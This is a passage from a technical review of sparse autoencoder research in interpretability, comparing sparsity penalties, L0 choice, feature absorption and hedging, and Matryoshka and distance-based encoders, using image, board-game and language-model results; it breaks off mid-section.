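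Edge detectors also appear under methods that differ in much more than the penalty. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, independent component analysis and models of plastic neural networks can all be rewritten as one kind of learning rule, and that a broad class of these rules produces oriented filters when trained on natural images. This suggests that the edge detectors depend more on the natural images than on any particular penalty.

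The prior still has to be sparse. In *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior* (1999), Olshausen and Millman noticed that coefficients learned with the log penalty didn't follow the prior it implies. The coefficients were either close to zero or clearly active, with few in between. They therefore let the method learn the prior from the data, as a mixture of two or three bell curves. The mixture wasn't sparse at the start of training but became sparse on its own, and the filters resembled the earlier ones. When they instead imposed a prior with two peaks, neither of them at zero, the localised, oriented filters disappeared.

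### Filters that appeared under a hard limit

In 2002 Dario Ringach showed that simple cells in monkeys are more varied than the edge detectors these models produce. Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, suspected that the form of the penalty caused the mismatch. They compared Sparsenet (Olshausen and Field's method with the log penalty) to a new network whose penalty, like L0, adds a fixed amount for each active unit. Both networks had three times as many filters as input dimensions.

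Sparsenet produced only edge detectors. The L0 network also produced round blobs with no orientation and filters with many parallel stripes. Ringach's recordings from 146 monkey cells contain both extra types, and the L0 network matched the overall distribution of those cells much better than Sparsenet did.

Rehn and Sommer also tested whether trimming Sparsenet's codes would give the same codes as the L0 network. They set Sparsenet's small coefficients to zero and refitted the rest, as in the L1-then-refit method. At every sparsity level they tested, the trimmed codes reconstructed images worse than the L0 network's codes with the same number of active units. The L0 network therefore chose better sets of units than L1-style shrinkage and trimming could.

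It is less clear that the form of the penalty produced the new filters. The inference method also changed, since Sparsenet finds its codes by gradient descent while the L0 network uses an approximate search that switches units on and off. The L0 network also used far fewer units per patch. Rehn and Sommer attribute the variety of filters to this smaller number of units, because each filter then learns from a small, tightly selected sample of patches. Another penalty might have had a similar effect if the network had used so few units.

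Each model's penalty weight was chosen to match the monkey data as closely as possible. Sparsenet still failed to produce some of the shapes found in that data, even at weights spanning several orders of magnitude. But dictionaries trained with L1 can produce the same qualitative variety of shapes without a hard limit if they have about four times as many filters as there are pixels.

### Features that are on or off

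Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, object to setting the sparsity level by hand, as Rehn and Sommer did. They compared three models, and in the last two the training procedure estimated the sparsity level from the images:

- **Standard sparse coding** uses a Laplace prior, the equivalent of L1, and adds the active features together.
- **Binary sparse coding** also adds them, but each feature is either on at a fixed strength or off.
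- **The occlusion model** has on-or-off features too, but at each pixel only the strongest active feature counts, roughly as a nearer object hides what is behind it.

All three models found many edge detectors. They differed most in the share of round filters, which was lowest for standard sparse coding, higher for binary coding and by far the highest for the occlusion model. In recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice, the share falls between those of the binary and occlusion models.

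Bornschein and colleagues explain this convincingly. Two crossing edge filters look like a blob when they are added together at reduced strength, so a dictionary with continuous coefficients can represent blobs without a filter for them. If features are only on or off, the sum of the two edges is too bright, and a separate blob filter becomes useful. Under the occlusion rule, no combination of edges looks like a blob, so the dictionary needs the filter. The photographs contain the same blobs in all three cases, but whether blobs appear among the learned features depends on what the model assumes about coefficients and how features combine.

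The binary and occlusion models share a prior and a fitting method, and the gap between them remained when Bornschein and colleagues fixed both at the same sparsity level. The rule for combining features therefore had a large effect by itself. The difference between standard and binary coding is harder to attribute to one cause, because the prior, the fitting method and the sparsity level all change at once.

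On four example patches, standard sparse coding had reconstruction errors between 0.08 and 0.12, while the occlusion model's were between 0.42 and 0.63. Yet the occlusion model's components usually corresponded to actual edges and corners in the patch, and those of standard sparse coding often didn't. Ranking penalties by reconstruction error, as many SAE comparisons do, can therefore favor the penalty whose components match the data's actual structure less often.

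### Replacing L1 in a language model

*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, replaces L1 with a smooth approximation of L0 in SAEs for an early layer of GPT-2 Small. The new penalty on a coefficient $a$ is

$$\frac{a}{a + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2.$$

A coefficient of 0.2 costs 0.5, a coefficient of 2 costs 0.91, and no coefficient can cost more than 1. The experimenter trained five SAEs with different penalty weights and compared them with an L1 SAE that Joseph Bloom had released. All had 24,576 features. The new SAE closest to Bloom's in sparsity did better on every count:

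| | L1 | L0 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 14.60 | 13.76 |
| Mean squared error | 0.00110 | 0.00078 |
| Dead features | 3,777 | 94 |

But the new SAEs also had an extra penalty on features that fire on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. In reply to a comment, the experimenter described the results of making only one of the two changes. With the L0 approximation alone, at least half the features often died and the error was several times higher, much as with L1 alone. With L1 and the extra penalty, the error was similar to that of the new SAEs, but about twice as many features were active. So it seems that the extra penalty prevented most of the dead features, and that replacing L1 with the L0 approximation roughly halved the number of active features needed for a given error.

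The experimenter then looked for each new feature's closest match in the L1 dictionary:

| Cosine similarity with the closest L1 feature | Share of the new features |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 10% |
| Above 0.8 | 32% |
| Above 0.686 | 50% |

For comparison, a random direction in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15 to its closest match among 24,576 other random directions. The two dictionaries clearly overlap, but half of the features are at least 47 degrees from their closest match (a similarity of 0.686 or less).

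These figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the penalty. A commenter suggested matching two L1 SAEs with each other as a control, but the discussion contains no result. The experimenter did say that the figures looked roughly similar for two of the new SAEs, which used the same penalty formula with different penalty weights. If that is right, changing the formula altered the dictionary about as much as changing the weight did. Changing only the seed can also make a large difference. Choi and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-160M, trained with L1 and no refitting, had an average similarity of only 0.29 across seeds, which leaves little room for a new penalty to make the matches worse.

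One group of features looks more like a real effect of the penalty. An SAE with the new penalty had seven features that fired on more than 20% of tokens. The L1 SAE lacked these features, but the same or very similar ones appeared in all five new SAEs. Several tracked a token's position in the text, and one fired on 99% of tokens. L1 penalizes such features heavily because it counts their full strength on every token, whereas the L0 approximation never adds more than 1 per token for each feature. This can't be the whole explanation, because a tanh penalty also levels off, yet it produced no such features in the same series of experiments. Anthropic's first tanh SAEs, however, had many.

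In *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) penalised the square root of each coefficient in SAEs for Pythia-70M and got lower error with fewer active features. They also removed the weakest activations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Board games with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether one penalty produces better features than another. Models trained on board games partly avoid this problem. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from Othello games. Its input doesn't include the board, but simple classifiers can predict the state of each square from its activations. Some of an SAE's features should therefore indicate facts about the board, such as that a particular square holds an enemy piece.

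A second LessWrong experiment compared several ways of enforcing sparsity on a version of OthelloGPT. Each method's score is the number of board facts, out of 180, that at least one individual feature detects with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Board facts detected |
|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 |
| $(L_1/L_2)^2$, a relative of Hoyer | 21 |
| L1 on all but the $k$ largest coefficients | 28 |
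| L1 | 29 |
| TopK | 34 |
| Smooth approximation of L0 | 38 |
| Limit that adapts to each input | 43 |
| Leaky TopK, which scales down the smaller coefficients instead of removing them | 45 |

Having some kind of sparsity made by far the biggest difference, as it did for photographs. The smaller gaps are hard to interpret. The L1 score of 29 comes from repeating an experiment that had found 33, so gaps of four or five may mean nothing. The comparison also favours the new methods, because L1 was tested with one previously chosen weight, while each of the other scores is the best from at least one batch of SAEs with different settings. The sparsity levels aren't comparable either. In the best SAE with the L0 approximation, about a third of all features had coefficients above 1 on an average input, which most researchers wouldn't call sparse.

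The low score for the Hoyer-like ratio fits the image-model results of Jacquier and colleagues, where L1 also gave more coherent features than the ratio did.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, ran a much larger test on models of chess and Othello, with over 500 SAEs for each game. Their new method, p-annealing, uses the same ReLU encoder as a standard SAE and changes only the penalty, to

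$$\lambda \sum_i z_i^{\,p}.$$

Training starts at $p = 1$, which is L1, and gradually lowers $p$ to 0.2. In a code with one coefficient of 4 and one of 0.04, the weak coefficient accounts for 1% of the penalty at $p = 1$ and 28% at $p = 0.2$. Lowering $p$ therefore shifts the penalty from strong features toward weak ones, as a good approximation of L0 should. It also changes the size of the sum over coefficients, so the method keeps adjusting $\lambda$ to hold the overall strength of the penalty about the same.

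Starting at a low $p$ worked less well because training tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The features an SAE learns can therefore depend on the penalties used earlier in training as well as on the final one.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the SAEs in two ways. For *coverage*, they found the feature that best detects each board fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these features' F1 scores. F1 combines how often a feature is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches. For *board reconstruction*, they took the features that are right at least 95% of the time about some board fact and measured how much of the board these features recover together.

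SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently had better coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation. The p-annealing and L1 SAEs used the same encoder, and the pattern held across many training runs, so this is good evidence that the form of the penalty matters by itself. The improvement can't come merely from making shrunken features larger again, because coverage compares each coefficient with the same feature's maximum, so multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change its score.

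The best scores from any of the methods were still far below those of supervised linear classifiers, or probes, trained on the same activations:

| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

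Random weights can reach an Othello coverage of 0.27 because even an uninformative feature can have an F1 well above zero for a common fact. A feature that always fires has an F1 of $2q/(1+q)$ for a fact that is true in a fraction $q$ of positions, or 0.26 for a fact that is true 15% of the time. A high board reconstruction score is harder to get by chance.

The two scores differ on the trained models because the features together recover most of the board, but often no single feature stands for a given piece on a given square. Some features detect whole arrangements of pieces, and each of those reliably indicates several board facts. These features count as wrong under the researchers' list, although the model may well use such arrangements. The probes show that the individual facts are available as directions, but none of the penalties came close to giving each fact its own feature.

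### Comparisons at the same sparsity

Most comparisons between L1 and newer methods match the sparsity level, but they also change the encoder. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than L1-trained ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features, and that the advantage grows with scale. Because TopK changes both the encoder and the penalty, this result doesn't show that an L0-style prior caused the improvement.

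SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others released in 2025, covers more than 200 SAEs, including L1, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK versions. Its main finding is that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which reconstructs slightly worse than the others but separates concepts much better. It keeps BatchTopK's limit on active features, and the improvement comes from changing the reconstruction loss so that smaller parts of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation on their own.

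Jacquier and colleagues' comparison comes closer to changing only the penalty, because it adds different penalties to the same TopK encoder with the same number of active features. The added penalties had modest effects on coherence compared with the differences in the crosscoder experiments, where L1 and BatchTopK gave different results for thousands of features.

An average score like this doesn't show which features depend on the penalty. Identifying them requires several training runs per penalty, because a feature can be missing from one run by chance. Suppose there are 24,576 possible features and each has a 50% chance of appearing in any run, whatever the penalty. With three runs per penalty, each feature has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in all the L1 runs and none of the L0 runs, so about 384 features would look specific to L1 even though the penalty had no effect. Six runs per penalty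 would reduce this to about six. The frequent features in GPT-2 Small recurred in all five SAEs with the new penalty, but the experimenter had only one L1 SAE to compare them with.

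## How many features are allowed at once

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that each dictionary has a right number of active features, and that SAEs trained with fewer learn the wrong features. It therefore disputes the common assumption that any reasonable number will do. Most of the comparisons in the previous section relied on that assumption, since they were designed to hold the number fixed. Papers on new SAE designs usually rely on it too. They train SAEs at a range of sparsity levels, plot reconstruction error against L0 and leave the choice of level to the user.

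### One feature too few

Their smallest test uses synthetic data with five true features at right angles to one another. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovers all five features.

BatchTopK limits the average number of active features, so the level need not be a whole number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a second SAE at 1.8, starting from the true dictionary, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The directions for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0. If feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative. Without any correlation, the four directions contained none of feature 0. Below a level of 1.7, the learned features hardly resembled the true ones.

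Too low a limit can push the learned directions to mix features. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present at strength 1, but the limit only leaves room for $i$. The correct direction for $i$ misses $j$, so the squared error is 1. Tilting that direction towards $j$ by 0.1 reduces the error to 0.80. On inputs where $i$ occurs without $j$, the same tilt adds only 0.01. The gain is proportional to the tilt and the harm to its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error.

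Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs whose encoder and decoder share their weights and which have no offset. If any inputs contain more active features than the limit, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. (Because TopK gives every input the same count, this usually rules out a limit equal to the average.)

The proof predicts a positive tilt for any two features that compete for a place, which doesn't match the negative and zero mixing in the experiments. This is probably because ordinary SAEs add a fixed offset to every reconstruction. The offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature. When it does, a tilt helps only if $i$ makes $j$ more or less likely than usual. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports an offset supplying this average in an SAE with a single learned feature, trained on data with two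 independent ones. The learned feature matched the first, and the offset contained the second at a strength of 0.2, the probability that it occurred.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

The larger test in *Sparse but Wrong* uses 50 true features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and a true L0 of 11. Training with an L0 of 11 recovers all the features. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature is a mixture, and the ones for frequent features are the worst. With an L0 of 18, many learned features are still correct, but others are mixtures. When the L0 is set above the true value, different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, so training doesn't favor the true one.

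Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to 5 active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their directions were very different from the true ones. A forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, gives a smaller example with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the wrong dictionary had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the true one.

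Plots of error against L0 can therefore be misleading. A training method that always found the true features would rank below existing methods at low L0. The problem goes away above the true L0, because the true dictionary reconstructs everything there, but nobody knows what the true L0 is in a language model. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs earned much of their reputation by reconstructing better than L1 SAEs at the same L0. Some of that advantage could come from better features and some from more effective mixing, and the plots don't separate the two. This ambiguity may be part of why SAEBench found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably help on practical tasks.

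The right L0 depends partly on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 features to represent 50 true ones, its features were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent true features were active at once on average. So the same L0 may be further from the right value for one dictionary than for another of a different size, even if both are trained on the same network.

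### Around 200 in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on two real networks, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at many sparsity levels. They scored each SAE by sparse probing, in which a simple classifier has to detect a known concept from a handful of SAE features. On a benchmark of over 100 such tasks, the scores peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. Most of the public SAEs whose sparsity level they could look up had an L0 below 100. If 200 is right, most of the SAEs that people study are too sparse, including many in earlier sections.

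At 200 active features, the level where probing works best, sparse recovery would be close to failing even with a random dictionary. The rule of thumb from the section on provable recovery, with a constant of 2, puts the limit at about 230 active features for 32,768 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, and about 200 in Llama 3.2 1B's 2,048. The match between this limit and the best level for probing may be a coincidence.

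Older results suggest a lower number. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how well single features in the Gemma Scope SAEs detect a word's first letter. Features scored best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Features from very sparse SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while features from dense SAEs caught more cases but were wrong more often. The authors warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, because the pattern varied from letter to letter.

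The two tests don't really contradict each other, because they differ in many ways. One uses JumpReLU SAEs and the other mainly BatchTopK, and a classifier that combines several features may work despite splitting that would make a single feature unreliable. Still, the figure of 200 comes from a few layers of two small models. The evidence that allowing very few features at once does harm is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

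### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have names for three ways in which a dictionary can misrepresent related concepts, and it is easy to confuse them.

**Splitting** replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature that fired on words starting with a capital L and another that fired on words starting with a small one, rather than a single feature for "starts with L". They detect splits by adding features to a probe one at a time. If a second feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the same concept. Splitting isn't necessarily harmful, because both halves are easy to recognise.

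In **absorption**, the general feature remains but has gaps. The "starts with S" feature fires on most words that start with S but not on a few, where a more specific feature supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

In **hedging**, an SAE blends several concepts into one feature because it lacks the capacity to represent them separately. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso introduced the term for dictionaries with too few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing at a low L0 as another form of hedging.

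| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature | Missing | Present, with gaps | Contaminated by related concepts |
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reconstruct |
| Relation between concepts | General and specific | Specific always implies general | Any correlation |
| Larger dictionary | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Lower L0 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

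Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, as an example with room for only one direction in the dictionary shows. A parent concept occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on another 10%, each at strength 1 and at right angles. A direction that represents only the parent has an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the child. The best direction is roughly the parent plus 0.3 of the child, with an error of 0.07. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the mixed feature fires on the same inputs as the pure one. A strong penalty can help when the two concepts are merely correlated, because the child then sometimes occurs without the parent and a mixed feature would fire on those inputs too, which increases the penalty. In a test with one learned feature, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso saw hedging with an L1 weight of 0.001 and none with 0.1.

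One study measured hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, training it further, and checking how much the old features' directions moved along the new ones. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, it should lose that part. In one case, the new feature was for style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most was for an HTML attribute used to link them. SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer hedged far more than larger ones, but some hedging remained even at 65,536.

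In these tests the sparsity level made little difference, except for BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0. The apparent conflict with *Sparse but Wrong* may come from the measurement, which only records what changes when the dictionary grows and the limit on active features stays fixed. Mixing caused by that limit could persist after new features are added, and the measurement would miss it.

### How both L0 and L1 reward absorption

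In Dorrell's labrador example, a child concept $c$ occurs only together with its parent $p$, both at strength 1, with directions at right angles. Replacing $c$ with the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ lowers L0 as well as L1:

| Code for an input with parent and child | L0 | L1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ alone | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The penalty stays the same for inputs with only the parent. If one in five inputs with the parent also has the child, the average L0 across all inputs with the parent falls from 1.2 to 1.0, and the average L1 falls from 1.2 to 1.08. A hard limit involves no penalty, but the merged direction still frees a place in the code for another feature.

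The example works only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. If they vary independently, the merged direction can't reproduce all the combinations by itself. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* therefore varies the strengths in its synthetic data to keep absorption out of its experiment on the sparsity level.

Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that absorption happens in practice. They first trained a four-feature SAE on synthetic data. It recovered all four features when they were independent. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the SAE learned the merged direction, and its encoder switched feature 0 off whenever feature 1 was present.

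One test in Gemma 2 2B used spelling, because the correct answer is known for every word. An SAE with an L0 of 59 had a feature that detected "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature was only about a fifth as similar as the main feature to the direction a linear probe found for "starts with S". But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

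Two interventions confirmed that the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

They then counted how often this occurs. A case counts if the probe detects the letter, none of the letter's own features are active, and one other feature aligned with the probe clearly has the largest effect on the answer. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public JumpReLU SAEs and some L1 and TopK SAEs they trained themselves. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. This is probably an underestimate because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction.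 The test stops working after layer 17 because by then the model has copied the information to another position in the text.

Someone who looks only at the strongest examples of the "starts with S" feature would not notice the cases it misses. This matters most when a feature is supposed to catch every case of something, such as deceptive behaviour.

### When the children disappear instead

The word "absorption" has since acquired a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a dictionary that keeps the parent and loses the children. They consider $k$ children active at once, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child's direction is a shared parent direction of length 1 plus a part of its own of length $\alpha$, and all these parts are at right angles. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, coding every child separately costs $\lambda k$ and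 leaves no error. Using the parent alone costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.28 with ten. With only one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. So a strong penalty can remove specific concepts as well as leave gaps in general ones, depending on how many related concepts occur together.

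The formula compares only two dictionaries, but a trained SAE can also learn a mixture that keeps the parent and some of the children's own parts. In synthetic tests, TopK SAEs switched about where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings and learned such a mixture in the other four. Zhang and colleagues examined SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, using families of related nouns. They measured how closely the dictionary matched the parent rather than the children. At two layers, the results followed the predicted order on families they hadn't used to develop the measure.

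They rule out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant features nearly agree, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe it, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so close agreement is expected under hedging and can't rule it out.

### Nested dictionaries

The most successful remedy for absorption so far is the Matryoshka SAE from the previous section, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries, which consist of the first $m_1$ features, the first $m_2$ features and so on up to all of them:

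$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

In the example with $p$ and $c$, suppose the parent feature is in the smallest dictionary and the child is only in a larger one. On an input that contains both, the smallest dictionary has an error of 1 if the parent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption would still save one active feature in the full dictionary, but it would increase the error in the smallest one.

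Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features and five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | about 50% longer |

The Matryoshka SAEs also kept or improved their scores on most tests as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, as expected if ordinary SAEs gain some of their accuracy through absorption.

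Another drawback of the nested dictionaries is hedging, which occurs in the inner ones because they are small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe the method as trading absorption for hedging. In the encoder, absorption gives the parent feature negative components of its children, so that it switches off when they are active, while hedging gives it positive components. They weighted each nested loss separately to try to make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave an almost perfect dictionary.

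On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 at each step from the full dictionary inwards beat both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, on splitting and on a test of removing one concept without affecting others. A closely related test, of removing a misleading correlation, favoured higher weights on the inner dictionaries, and the paper has no explanation for this. The paper also shows that a single weight can't always balance every parent and child. Where the cancellation succeeds, it depends on how often the concepts occur together, so the right weights for one kind of text may be wrong for another.

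Later work addresses problems that Matryoshka training leaves unsolved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tries to reduce the remaining redundancy and make the features more stable. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn the hierarchy itself, on the grounds that a flat dictionary can always lower L0 by storing combinations such as "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". Making the dictionary much larger does not reliably fix absorption, although parent features sometimes return in very large dictionaries.

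### Reading the right level from the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right level by measuring how much the learned directions mix concepts. Most features should be absent from any given input, so if each direction stands for one concept, most directions should have a dot product near zero with the activation. For their first score, the decoder projection, they compute these products for every direction and input in a batch, sort them from highest to lowest, and take a value roughly halfway down the list. Directions that mix concepts respond to many inputs and raise this value.

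The latest version of the paper relies on a simpler score, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. If two otherwise perpendicular directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their similarity is 0.09 instead of 0.

In the 50-feature model, both scores are lowest at or near the true L0 of 11, but the decoder projection is almost flat just above it and is harder to read in language models. Llama 3.2 1B has a clear minimum, while one layer of Gemma 2 2B has a long shallow region with the lowest point somewhere inside it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the elbow, just before the score rises steeply as L0 decreases, because probing works best there, at an L0 of about 200. The steep rise makes the score a good warning that L0 is too low, but the score and the probing results aren't independent evidence, because probing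 was used to decide how to read the score.

Treating a low score as a sign of a good dictionary also assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives "cat" and "dog" similar directions, a correct dictionary will have some overlap. Nelson and colleagues showed that low overlap alone can't identify the true features.

There may not be a single right level either. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the distribution of projections at different values of L0. At 750, the peak around zero was even narrower than at 200, which suggests cleaner features, but a large hump also appeared at high values, which suggests mixing. They suspect that 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. The forum post's results on synthetic data make this plausible, since a low limit damaged frequent features first and a high limit damaged rare features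 first. In the same post, an SAE recovered all 20 true features when it was trained on two reconstruction errors at once, one with a limit below the true level and one with a limit above it. The two errors had to be weighted suitably, and nobody has shown that the method works in a language model.

JumpReLU can adapt better than BatchTopK because each feature has its own threshold. In language models, it kept more of its probing performance at high L0. In the 50-feature model, its L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. The hard-thresholding rule may explain this stability. As long as $\lambda$ is below the squared strength of most true features, those features stay on and no others are worth adding. Such a plateau could reveal the right L0 if real features are clearly stronger than noise.

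*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic data, includes a controller that adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training until an L1 or JumpReLU SAE reaches a chosen L0, the average number of features active at once. This allows SAEs to be compared at the same sparsity, but the user still has to choose the target L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to set the target automatically during training, using their similarity score. They had to start with a high L0 and lower it slowly, because an SAE that spends time below the right L0 can stay damaged. The procedure worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

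Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing sparsity with description length. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to somebody who already has the dictionary. The message must specify which features are active, how strong they are, and what error remains, and the best SAE has the shortest message. This removes the incentive to keep enlarging the dictionary, because identifying one feature out of 32,768 takes 15 bits and identifying one out of a million takes 20. On images of handwritten digits, the criterion favoured features for strokes over features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

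When using description length, the researcher must still choose how accurately the message reproduces the activation. More accuracy justifies more active features, much as a smaller $\lambda$ does. Minimizing description length doesn't automatically prevent absorption either. Suppose the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent and at fixed strengths. If the message encodes each feature independently, specifying which are active takes an average of 1.10 bits with the true dictionary and 1.01 with the absorbed one. A code that accounts for which features occur together takes 0.99 bits with either dictionary. This removes the absorbed dictionary's advantage, but the true dictionary does better only if the features' strengths vary enough to make the merged direction inaccurate.

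## What shape a concept is assumed to have

A limit of 200 active features is a limit on directions, and it amounts to a limit of 200 concepts only if each concept takes up exactly one direction. In some models, the days of the week do not meet this condition. An SAE also limits where in activation space a concept can lie, because its encoder can make a feature fire only in regions of a certain shape.

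### The region where a feature fires

Hindupur and colleagues work out these regions by treating an encoder's final step as a projection, which replaces a vector with the nearest vector in some allowed set. Suppose the encoder's weighted sums for three features are (2, −1, 0.5). ReLU returns the nearest vector with no negative entries, (2, 0, 0.5). TopK with $k = 1$ returns the nearest vector with no negative entries and at most one non-zero entry, (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a switch that projects onto zeros and ones.

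With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. The region where it fires is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A feature can therefore respond to a single concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

With TopK, a feature fires where its weighted sum is among the $k$ largest. Moving an activation twice as far from the SAE's offset in the same direction doubles every sum and leaves their ranking unchanged. Each feature therefore fires in a set of pyramids with their tips at the offset, and TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by distance. It also uses $k$ features for every input, which assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

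To test these predictions, Hindupur's team first made six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distances 1 and 3 from the centre. The three near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three far ones, and any half-plane that contains a point inside a triangle also contains at least one of its corners. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature that fires on a near cluster must therefore fire on a far one too. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both had features that detected a far cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but none that scored above 0.5 on a near one. TopK features did rather poorly on both near and far clusters.

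A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more dimensions and passed 80% on nearly all of them. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which also lets the number of features used vary between inputs.

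### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for data like this. SpaDE (short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder) gives each feature a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space instead of a direction. The code depends on the squared distances from the activation to the prototypes:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_i = -\lambda\,\|x - w_i\|_2^2.$$

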